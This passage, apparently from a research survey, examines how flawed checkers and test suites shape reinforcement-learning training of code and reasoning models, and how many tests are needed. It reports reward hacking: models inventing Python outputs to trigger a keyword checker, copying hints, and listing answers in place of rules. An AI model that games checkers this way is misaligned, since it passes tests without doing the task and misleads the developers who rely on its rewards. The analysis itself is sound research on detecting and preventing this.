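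Researchers have mostly studied this effect among correct answers, where it only reduces variety. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability under the base model. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which a softmax policy could give any of three correct outputs, and training concentrated its probability on the one that was most likely at the start.

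Moya and colleagues work out the version with one correct response, one false accept and one rejected response. The logarithm of the ratio between false accepts and correct responses grows at the rate

(1 − pass rate) × (w − c),

which is 0.35 × 0.55, or about 0.19, in the example. The sign depends only on which of the two is more common. If the correct program starts ahead, training crowds out the false accept instead. A model that writes 20 per cent correct programs and 8 per cent false accepts can't get beyond 71 per cent correct by selection, but in this three-program setting gradient training would take it towards 100 per cent. So training can do better than selection as well as worse.

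The correct rate can rise even as the share of false accepts grows, because both can take probability from the rejected program. When correct programs are very rare, the correct rate starts to fall once the false accept has more than half of the probability. At a correct rate of 5 per cent, that threshold is about 54 per cent. If a model starts with 5 per cent correct and 40 per cent false accepts, its correct rate would therefore rise at first and then fall.

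Training can make a false accept more likely relative to each correct program, even when the correct programs are more likely in total. Suppose a model writes each of 60 correct programs 1 per cent of the time, one false accept 5 per cent of the time, and one rejected program the rest of the time. The false accept gains on each correct program, and by the time the pass rate reaches 99 per cent, precision has fallen from 92 to 90 per cent. The correct rate still rises from 60 to 89 per cent, because the model almost stops writing the rejected program long before the false accept can displace the correct ones.

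The natural gradient, a different update rule, avoids the problem in these small cases. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the logits change. For softmax, this cancels the factor that favours common programs. In the first example, the logits of both passing programs rise at the same rate, 0.35, so the model keeps writing 12 falsely accepted programs for each correct one. The correct rate rises from 5 per cent towards 7.7 per cent, as it does under the reweighting that describes ideal selection.

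### Habits shared across tasks

A language model uses the same weights for all its tasks rather than a separate logit for every program, so a change that helps on one task can alter what it writes on another.

A simple model shows how this can lower correctness. Suppose a model approaches each task either carefully or with a shortcut, such as handling only the most common kind of input. The careful method is correct with probability m and otherwise fails the tests. The shortcut is always wrong, but it passes on a share s of the tasks, the ones with weak tests. If the model takes the shortcut with probability h, then

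correct rate = (1 − h) × m

pass rate = (1 − h) × m + h × s.

Increasing h by one percentage point changes the pass rate by s − m points. Taking the shortcut more often therefore raises the pass rate whenever the shortcut passes on a larger share of tasks than the careful method solves. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.4, always taking the shortcut instead of never taking it raises the pass rate from 30 to 40 per cent and lowers the correct rate from 30 per cent to zero. The natural gradient does not help here, because a single setting controls every task.

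A model that could recognise the weakly tested tasks would take the shortcut only on those. It would pass 58 per cent of the time and still be correct 18 per cent of the time. In either case, the incentive to take the shortcut is greatest on hard tasks, where m is low.

Another advantage of wrong programs that are easier to produce is that the model finds them sooner. GRPO provides no further learning signal from a task once every program in the group passes, so a model that finds an easy wrong program that passes early on may never learn to solve the task. Its rate of correct programs then levels off below what training with a perfect checker would have produced, even if it never falls below its starting point.

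Moya and colleagues give a general condition for the share of false accepts among passing responses to grow. The sum of two terms must be positive. The first is never negative and increases with the current share of false accepts, because common false accepts contribute more to the update. The second depends on how changing the weights to favour one response affects the probabilities of others. It is positive if the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false accepts over correct responses. If it is negative enough to outweigh the first term, the share shrinks.

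Simulations tested the theory on policies whose options share features. When false accepts initially made up 10 per cent of what the checker accepted, correctness improved throughout training. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the start. With separate logits, training would favour a single correct response that began with 70 per cent of the accepted probability over a single false accept with the other 30, so shared features can evidently let false accepts win even when they start out less probable.

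Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct responses, 30 per cent false accepts and 40 per cent rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the checker on 99.4 per cent of test prompts but was correct on 2.2 per cent.

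Correct responses and false accepts were equally common at the start in that mixture, so the three-program example would predict that they remain so. Copying the hint probably won out because it works on every prompt, whereas a correct response requires applying the rules afresh each time. The hint was a deliberate trap, and the result doesn't show how often ordinary tests contain one.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record (every prompt, response, reward and update) would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct, so someone watching only the rewards could not have noticed the problem. Labels from an audit help. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the labels to steer each update away from known false accepts, the final model was correct on 95.2 per cent of test prompts.

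### One word that always passes

The clearest demonstration with larger models uses arithmetic instead of code. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that accepts only correct answers, then added deliberate errors. In some runs, the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". Every correct answer still passed, so these checkers, like a one-sided suite, erred only by accepting wrong responses.

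They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, each model gave four answers to each of 64 new questions. They then tested the models on 500 other questions, with 16 attempts per question. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

| What the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct answers only | 85.6 | 93.5 |
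| Also half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Also wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Also anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Only the "python" checker made the models less correct than they were before training. The runs with "Certainly" and with nearly right answers levelled off above the starting point but well below what the perfect checker achieved. These gains look smaller against a fairer baseline, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3 per cent when sampled less randomly.

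When the magic word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum properly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637.

After training with "Certainly", the Qwen model still got at least one of its 16 attempts right on 90 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent after training with the perfect checker. The gap was larger for OLMo, which reached 83 per cent instead of 96. After training with "python", the figures were 4 per cent for Qwen and 21 per cent for OLMo.

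The results were similar with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in shorter runs on a model with 32 billion parameters.

### What separates a plateau from a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain a given pattern, score each one as GRPO would with a perfect checker, and average the scores.

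Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of its questions correctly. The standard deviation of the true reward is 0.4, so a correct answer scores (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and a wrong one scores −0.5. If responses containing some phrase are correct 30 per cent of the time, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are correct only 10 per cent of the time, it is −0.25. In this example, the conditional advantage is positive exactly when responses with the phrase are correct more often than average.

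To test the idea, they trained OLMo3-7B about 60 more times. Each time, the checker accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's responses. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
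| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, since they spread along with good answers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to a collapse; in the "reason step by" run, the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over. Rare ones mostly did no harm, because the model stopped using them before they could spread.

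This partly agrees with the three-program example, in which the more common way of passing becomes dominant. But "reason step by" appeared in only 12.8 per cent of responses, when the model was already answering about 16 per cent of questions correctly. The phrase still became dominant, presumably because it passes on every question, while each sum needs a new answer.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training, and the results were similar to those with a perfect checker.

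The effect also depends on how reliably the checker accepts wrong answers. When it accepted "python" responses only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50 per cent the models didn't exploit the word at all. A fixed test suite is closer to the original experiment, because it accepts the same wrong program every time unless its tests are flaky.

Removing false accepts can make training go worse. The checker that accepted nearly right answers allowed errors both above and below the true value. Egashira and colleagues cut this range in half, so that the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The new checker had strictly fewer false accepts, yet the models ended up less accurate, particularly OLMo, probably because all the remaining false accepts pushed the model in one direction. The paper calls these errors "asymmetric", which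 is unrelated to whether a test suite is one-sided.

Using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that would have levelled off. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate and needed the checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Training on real tests

Keyword triggers are artificial, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the false accepts that occur naturally in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before seeing the results.

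Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in two ways on the same 250 tasks. The reward came from MBPP's original tests (about three per task) for one version and from the extra tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per task) for the other. Each version had five runs of 400 GRPO steps. Zhang then scored both on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, using extra tests of the same kind.

The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other version. On the new tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Training on the weak tests still made the model more correct overall, as both versions improved on the base model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval.

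Zhang decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the upper limit on the loss was 0.75. That is small in absolute terms, but training improved the model by only about 2 points in total, so the data don't rule out that the weak tests reduced the possible gain by about a third.

The extra tests aren't a perfect measure of correctness either. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests and failed the extra ones. An estimated 47.57 per cent were wrong (95 per cent interval 36.4 to 60.5). The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, inputs that the task didn't allow, or time limits. Revisions to the audit rules had lowered this estimate from 68.84 per cent. The experiment therefore compares tests that accept wrong programs with tests that sometimes reject correct ones.

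False accepts did not become clearly more common during training, as they should have if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. They made up 14.5 per cent of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference well within the noise. Zhang also found that, on the task that produced wrong programs most persistently, all 55 were different, so the model hadn't settled on one.

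Most of the errors were there before training. Zhang took 16 samples per task from the untrained model and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This failure rate predicted well which tasks would later reward false accepts, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks the samples had flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were apparent false accepts, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest. Zhang also sampled the untrained models again on 11 of the worst tasks. On nine of these, the untrained models' false accepts showed the same characteristic mistake at least as often as the trained models' did.

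This is close to what selection among a fixed model's outputs would produce, but training did push the model towards wrong programs. In 11.9 per cent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was an apparent false accept, so all the positive reinforcement went to programs that the extra tests reject.

Two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, showed the same pattern during training. Zhang later ran both for 800 steps and again found no growth in false accepts. The evidence is fairly good for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, because the Llama experiment had about a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

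There is also no consistent sign of harm on the 47 new problems known to have weak original tests, where damage might not show up in the overall average. The Qwen model trained on those tests scored 1.60 points lower on these problems than the other version, but the DeepSeek model trained on them scored 1.39 points higher than its counterpart.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

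Natural loopholes can spread when one trick works on many tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The checker applied the rule to the trains in the question and compared the results with the known directions.

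A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues applied each rule to a copy of the task in which all the trains and cars had new names, so that a list of the old names would fail but a rule about red cars would still work.

Two copies of Olmo-3-7B were trained for about 500 steps, one with each checker. For the copy trained with the original checker, scores on the two checks stayed close until about step 250. After that, its score on the original checker kept rising while its score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The copy trained on the renamed tasks showed almost no gap.

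The weak checker therefore stopped the model from improving at finding rules but didn't make it worse. With only one run per checker, it is hard to say whether the model's performance would have stayed flat or declined in a longer run.

Helff and colleagues also looked for lists of names in the answers of finished models, using 1,000 tasks of increasing difficulty. GPT-5 produced 4 such lists, GPT-5-nano produced 368, and models that hadn't been trained with automatic checkers produced none. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in full, so this comparison partly relies on guesses about which models had such training.

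The comparison is cleaner for the open Olmo models. Olmo-3-32B never listed names, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more training of the same kind, did so 13 times.

Across all the models, about 40 of the lists came from the easier half of the tasks and about 460 from the harder half, and GPT-5-nano produced most of them. The formula with m and s would predict this, since listing names works equally well on every task while finding the rule gets harder. GPT-5-mini also listed names more often when it had more time to reason, from 0 tasks at the lowest setting to 32 and then 84.

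### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. This explains most of the differences above.

The word "python" passes on every sum, a copied hint on every digit puzzle, and a list of names on every train problem. In each case the model needs to learn only one habit, and each success strengthens it for the other tasks. In MBPP, a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually fails another's, so rewarding false accepts doesn't reinforce a single habit. Random errors are even harder to exploit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that if the checker never rejects a correct answer, random errors only delay learning.

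The loss in accuracy also depends on whether the habit interferes with solving the task. Accuracy levels off when the habit is opening with "Certainly", which doesn't interfere, but collapses when the habit is inventing a program's output.

On this account, test suites are most dangerous when they all share the same gap. If none of the suites for a thousand list-handling tasks included an empty list or a negative number, ignoring such inputs would be rewarded on every task, much as the word "python" was. Gaps that differ from task to task should do less harm, even if there are more of them. None of these studies tested this prediction directly on code.

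None of this covers models that edit their own tests, which changes the proxy reward itself.

Zhang's result is the most relevant to ordinary programming tests, but it is also the easiest to overgeneralize. It covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and at most 800 training steps. Helff and colleagues saw no gap for the first 250 steps with a larger model, and results from the Olmo models suggest that longer training can bring out shortcuts that were absent earlier.

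The effect of model size is unclear. Stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass, as Iyengar found on HumanEval, and these models may also be better at finding loopholes. But they also solve more tasks correctly, so they have less to gain from a shortcut. GPT-5 listed names far less often than GPT-5-nano.

Most of the other evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how faulty checkers affect training on long tasks where a model works as an agent, such as fixing issues in real software projects. Experiments would be most useful there, because audits of the test suites for these tasks have found many false accepts and many false rejects.

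## How many tests are enough when the program is chosen to pass them?

Suppose we test programs on random inputs. If we choose a program before drawing the tests, and it fails on 1 per cent of inputs, 459 tests will expose it with 99 per cent probability. If we instead choose one of 2^1000 candidates because it passes the tests, the standard bound requires about 70,000 tests. Both figures assume that no test fails a correct program. Without that assumption, the bound can rise to millions of tests.

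Adding valid tests never makes selection from a fixed model worse, but this isn't guaranteed for a new training run on the larger suite. In practice, the added tests often reject some correct programs.

### Two sample sizes

Let ε be the share of inputs on which a program fails, and δ the risk we accept of missing the fault. As in the calculation for auditing programs, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. To keep this below δ, we need

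n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε and δ both 0.01, the right-hand side is 458.2, so we need 459 tests.

Passing 459 tests no longer gives the same assurance if we choose the program because it passed. Each program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has a 1 per cent chance of passing all 459 tests. Out of a million such programs, about 10,000 would pass, and a search for passing programs would find them.

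To allow for the search, let H be the set of programs it could return and |H| their number.

1. A program that fails on at least a share ε of inputs passes n tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. The chance that at least one such program passes is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| × e^(−εn). This step is the union bound.
3. Keeping that below δ requires n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

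For 2^1000 candidates, ln|H| is about 693 and the bound is about 69,800.

In learning theory, the tests are training examples, and a program that passes them all is a hypothesis consistent with the data. The bound on how many tests are enough is often called an Occam bound, because a learner restricted to short descriptions has fewer hypotheses and needs fewer examples. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate programs, so doubling that number adds only about 69 tests when the tolerated error rate is 1%.

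The relevant candidates are the programs that the test results could lead us to choose:

| How we get the program | Candidates | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before we draw the tests | 1 | 459 |
| Best of 1,000 programs written without the tests | 1,000 | about 1,150 |
| Any program that passes | 2^1000 | about 70,000 |

Training falls between the last two rows. If a model trains on one task, receives only a pass-or-fail result for each attempt, and the random numbers used in training are fixed, then T results can lead to at most 2^T different final programs. A thousand attempts could therefore reach the whole allowance of 2^1000, although a real training run is unlikely to extract that much information from its rewards.

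### Rare faults and badly chosen inputs

Passing even 70,000 tests shows only that a program probably fails on less than 1 per cent of inputs. Such a program can still be wrong, and then its true reward is 0. Program B, for example, starts its running maximum at 0, so it fails on lists whose numbers are all negative. If each test is a list of ten numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative, only one list in 1,024 is all negative, and B passes all of 459 tests about 64 per cent of the time.

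To rule out every fault on M equally likely inputs, we would have to set ε to 1/M. The bound is then larger than M, so testing each input once would take fewer tests.

Well-chosen tests can do far better than random ones, since a single all-negative list catches B. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task for which random tests are almost useless. The program must add the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, because they are shallow. It exceeds the time limit on a long chain, which a random generator almost never produces.

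### How long a program must be to store the answers

A program can pass without solving the task by storing the answers to the tests. For example, it can return 3 whenever the list is [3, 1, 2]. The union bound limits how many answers it can store.

There are 2^L programs of L bits, if we pad shorter ones with spaces. The chance that any of them fails on a share ε of inputs and still passes n tests is at most 2^L × (1 − ε)^n. A bad program therefore needs roughly log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits per test to have a good chance of passing.

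Consider random lists of ten different numbers. Program C, which returns the first number, is right one time in ten, so ε is 0.9. Each test then uses up log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of a program's length, which is just enough to record which of the ten positions holds the largest number. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, can store about 300 such answers. With 304 tests, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any program of that length passes while failing on 90 per cent of inputs.

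A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs needs only 0.0145 bits per test, because its general rule already gets most inputs right. Subtle faults therefore take many more tests to exclude than stored answers do.

Real test suites are often small enough for a program to store all the answers. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 4,000 problems in TACO, a large collection of competition problems, have five tests or fewer, while a program of 2,000 characters could hold thousands of answers.

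The model also needs information about what to store. The tests may appear in its prompt, in the logs of failed attempts or in its training data. If the only feedback is whether the program passed, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt.

Counting every possible program is also pessimistic, because a model would almost never write most of them. We can instead divide the risk δ among programs in proportion to the probability P with which the base model writes each one. The requirement for a given program becomes

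n ≥ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A program that the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,150 tests, while a long table of answers that it would almost never write needs many more. These numbers hold only if the base model has not already learned from the tests.

### What hidden tests add

If nobody uses a set of tests until the program is final, the first calculation applies again. With 459 new random tests, the probability of exposing a fault that affects 1 per cent of inputs is 99 per cent, however long the program is and however the model arrived at it. A program that relies on stored answers is even easier to catch, because if it is right on one new input in ten, it passes two new tests only 1 per cent of the time.

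Keeping the tests out of the prompt isn't enough. SWE-bench doesn't show its tests to the model, but a model trained with rewards for passing them still learns from the results. Choosing between finished models also weakens the guarantee. If a developer compares 100 models on the same hidden tests and keeps the best, the union bound implies that about 460 more tests are needed to restore it.

Hidden tests also miss faults that their inputs never trigger. If the visible and hidden lists contain only positive numbers, B passes both sets of tests.

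### When correct programs can fail

With valid tests, a single failure is enough to discard a program. If some tests are invalid, correct programs fail too, so we have to compare how often different programs fail.

The share of failures observed in n random tests typically differs from the true share by something like 1/√n. To separate two programs whose failure rates differ by ε, this error has to be smaller than ε, so n has to be on the order of 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound make this precise. If

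n ≥ 2 × (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ every observed failure rate is within ε/2 of the true one, and the program with the fewest failures is within ε of the best available. For 2^1000 candidates and the same ε and δ, this comes to about 14 million tests, 200 times as many as before.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for tests that a model writes itself. They take N candidate programs, at least one of them correct, pool K generated tests, and choose the candidate that passes the most. Let u be the probability that a test has a wrong expected output, and v the probability that a valid test catches a given wrong candidate, taking the candidate that is hardest to catch. If v is greater than u and the tests are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

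(N − 1) × e^(−K(v − u)²/2).

For 16 candidates, v = 0.01 and no invalid tests, the bound guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only with about 146,000 tests. In fact 728 are enough, because without invalid tests a wrong program can win only by passing every test. The square in the bound therefore reflects a real need for more tests only when invalid tests are common compared with the tests that catch the wrong program. If u were above v, more tests could make the choice worse.

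The bound is not very informative for the experiments in the same paper. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, it is below 1 only if v − u is more than about 0.58. Selection still raised the accuracy of a trained 7-billion-parameter model on TACO from 24.1 to 35.4 per cent. Using four tests per candidate instead of one raised it only to 36.4 per cent.

### Does adding tests always help?

A valid test never rejects a correct program. For a fixed model, adding one therefore leaves c, the share of programs that are correct, unchanged and can't increase w, the share that are wrong but accepted. This means precision, c / (c + w), can't fall. If 20 per cent of a model's programs are correct and 8 per cent are false accepts, adding a test that rejects half of the false accepts raises precision from 71 to 83 per cent.

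A similar guarantee holds for a search that tries programs in a fixed order and returns the first to pass. If it returns a correct program, adding a test doesn't change the result, because every earlier program still fails and the correct one passes the new test too. If it returns a wrong program, adding a test may lead it to a correct program or to another wrong one.

The order in which the search ranks programs has to be independent of the tests. If the search returns whichever passing program runs fastest on the suite, a new test can change the ranking and put a wrong program that passes ahead of a correct one.

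A new training run with stricter tests is not guaranteed to produce a better model. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the range of wrong answers that a checker accepted, and the models they trained were less accurate. Stricter tests can also leave the model with less to learn from. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had to skip 25 per cent of batches in one training run because all the attempts earned the same reward. Harder tests raised that share by 3 percentage points.

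Adding tests usually doesn't change whether the suite is hackable. For a random policy on one task, a one-sided suite is hackable whenever correct programs, false accepts and rejected programs are all available. If new tests catch 99 out of 100 false accepts, the suite is still hackable because one remains.

Adding a test can make a suite hackable under this definition, even though the suite is clearly better for selection. Suppose a policy can write only Program A, Program B and a variant of B that starts at −1000. All three pass the original tests, so the proxy reward is constant and nothing can raise it. If we add the test [−4, −2], B fails but the variant still passes, so all three classes are now available.

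### Letting failures choose the next test

Some program synthesis systems use the fact that valid tests never remove a correct program. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, built one in which a programmer writes a "sketch", a program with some constants left blank, and a separate specification. The system looks for values of the blanks that make the sketch agree with the specification on every input:

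there exists c such that, for all x, P(x) = S(x, c).

Here P is the specification, S the sketch, c the values for the blanks and x the input. Checking every x for every c would take far too long, so the system alternates between two easier problems. A synthesiser finds values that work on a small set of inputs. A verifier then looks for an input on which the resulting program is wrong. If it finds one, the system adds that counterexample to the set and the synthesiser tries again. If none exists, the program is correct. This method is now called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

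We can use it to find the largest number in a list. Let the sketch be Program B with its starting value left blank, and let the numbers be 32-bit integers. The synthesiser begins with the three original tests, [3, 1, 2], [5] and [1, 9]. One possible run is:

| Round | Starting value proposed | Counterexample | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | [−4, −2] | −2 |
| 2 | −1000 | [−2000] | −2000 |
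| 3 | −2^31, the smallest 32-bit integer | none | |

The third program is correct because no number in the list can be smaller than the program's starting value. Two extra tests were enough to find it, but a fixed suite with the same five tests would also accept a program that starts at −2500.

Each counterexample removes at least the current candidate and never a correct one. If the set of candidates is finite, the loop must therefore end, either with a correct program or with proof that the sketch can't produce one. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) places such loops within learning theory and gives other conditions for them to end. One of these uses Occam learners, which favour simple candidates that fit the examples so far.

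A loop that is guaranteed to end can still take a very long time. Suppose the synthesiser always proposes the largest starting value that fits the tests so far, and the verifier returns the counterexample whose number is closest to zero. The verifier answers 0 with [−1] and −1 with [−2], and the loop takes more than two billion rounds. If the verifier returned [−2^31] in the first round, that one test would rule out every wrong starting value. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) studies this kind of difference by defining verifiers that return the smallest counterexample, or only counterexamples below a certain size.

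Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the loop usually needed only a few rounds on practical problems. It filled in the most complex part of an implementation of AES encryption in about an hour.

All of this depends on the verifier. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the verifier's job as showing that no input violates the specification, usually with an automatic logic solver. Most programs that language models write have no formal specification to give such a solver. A model or a random generator can search for counterexamples instead, but finding none doesn't prove the program correct. If the search returns an invalid counterexample, the loop permanently discards correct programs.

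### Making stronger tests in practice

The main difficulty in generating tests is getting the expected outputs right, as Rajan's defective tests showed. Ye, Chambon, He and their colleagues all use a model only to produce the inputs, mostly by having it write small programs that generate them. They take the outputs from existing solutions. He and colleagues keep the outputs only if two human-written solutions agree on more than 90 per cent of the inputs. Ye and colleagues also have the model write a validator that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement. Depending on the model, a quarter to a half of the generated tests failed their checks.

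He and colleagues added inputs in stages and compared the results with the contest sites' own verdicts. For programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over four levels of difficulty, they found:

| Inputs in the suite | Passing programs that are correct | Correct programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| Also random inputs within the problem's limits | 64.7% | 92.0% |
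| Also inputs designed to defeat flawed solutions | 79.2% | 91.7% |

In the last stage, the model describes some plausible but flawed solutions, then writes generators for inputs that would break them. It does this before anyone has written those solutions as programs.

Precision nearly doubled, and few correct programs were lost. The paper reports a loss of no more than 1 per cent, but its results for a 14-billion-parameter model show the share of correct programs that pass falling from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent. Even with the full suite, only 56 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs are correct on the hardest problems.

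Ye and colleagues' best test suites caught 95.6 per cent of wrong programs, compared with 89.3 per cent for TACO's original tests, so the share of wrong programs accepted fell from 10.7 to 4.4 per cent. They then cut the suites to about a fifth of their size, keeping tests that exposed errors in a sample of flawed programs, and still caught 94.7 per cent. That last figure may be too high, since they produced the flawed programs for the evaluation in the same way as the sample. The same selection problem arises when a program is chosen to pass a particular suite. Because they measured only wrong programs, their results don't show how often the suites reject correct ones.

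Xu and colleagues take the riskier approach of training a model to write both inputs and outputs. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a test if a known correct solution passes it. In the second stage, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail. They don't start with the second reward because a weak model almost never earns it.

Xu and colleagues switch stages when about 75 per cent of the generated tests are valid. If 16 tests were each valid with that probability, all 16 would be valid only about 1 per cent of the time, and a rule that required passing every test would reject nearly every correct program. Counting how many tests each program passes avoids this problem. They also base the reward for writing programs only on the dataset's own tests.

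### Trading false accepts for false rejects

Chambon and colleagues give the most detailed account of the drawbacks of stronger tests. They generated tests for a sample of competition problems and ran them on human solutions that were already labeled. The figures below show the share of solutions that passed before and after they added the new tests, when they had not yet filtered out bad tests.

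| | Solutions labelled wrong | Solutions labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 257 problems | 8.27% → 2.11% | 99.99% → 89.98% |
| A hard problem with many subtle cases | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% |
| A problem with missed edge cases | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% |
| A problem whose new inputs were too slow | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% |
| A problem with an input that broke the rules | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% |

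In the second row, the new tests accept far fewer wrong programs but reject 30 of the 154 solutions labelled correct, about a fifth. Some or all of those 30 may contain bugs that the original tests missed. The original tests accepted 100 per cent of the solutions labelled correct because Chambon and colleagues had already removed any solution that failed those tests. After inspecting the problem, they concluded that the original suite had left many subtleties unchecked.

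Even on the pessimistic assumption that all 30 solutions were correct, the new suite would be better for a model that can make several attempts. If a model is correct 20 per cent of the time and its programs pass at the same rates as the human ones, the new suite raises the share of its passing programs that are correct from 55 to 87 per cent. But it lowers the chance of getting a correct program accepted in one attempt from 20 to 16 per cent, and it is better than the old suite only when the model has at least four attempts.

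The losses also vary widely between problems, which the average doesn't show. The pass rate of solutions labelled correct didn't change on 121 of the 257 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20. If the rejected solutions to one of those 20 problems share a method that a model relies on, the model may lose almost all its reward on that problem.

Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered the results, aiming to remove new tests on which more than 20 per cent of the solutions labelled correct ran out of time or more than 40 per cent failed in other ways. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected over a quarter of these solutions or accepted 5 per cent of the wrong ones. This protects correct programs, but it can also discard a valid test that has found a widespread bug. They acknowledge that a threshold is not enough to distinguish such a test from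 a faulty one.

### Whether stronger tests train better models

Three of the studies each trained the same model on the same problems with weaker and stronger tests. The table shows the percentage of single attempts at later problems that were correct. LiveCodeBench is a regularly updated collection of programming problems, and the studies used different parts of it, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

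| Study and model | Scored on | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 18.7 | 20.1 |
| Chambon and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | their own problems | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| Chambon and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | LiveCodeBench | 44.2 | 42.1 |

He and colleagues' model scored 38.5 per cent before training, so training with the original tests appears to have made it slightly worse, though 105 problems are too few to measure a difference of one or two points. The gap between the original and stronger tests was clearer with ten attempts per problem, where the model solved 68 problems (64.8 per cent) after training with the stronger tests and 60 (57.1 per cent) with the original ones.

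All four models that Ye and colleagues trained gained 0.6 to 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench. They also show that weak tests can stall training. On a random sample of problems from KodCode, a collection of machine-written tasks, the reward quickly rose to nearly 1, and the model had little left to learn because almost every program passed. It ended at 16.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench, barely above its starting score of 15.9.

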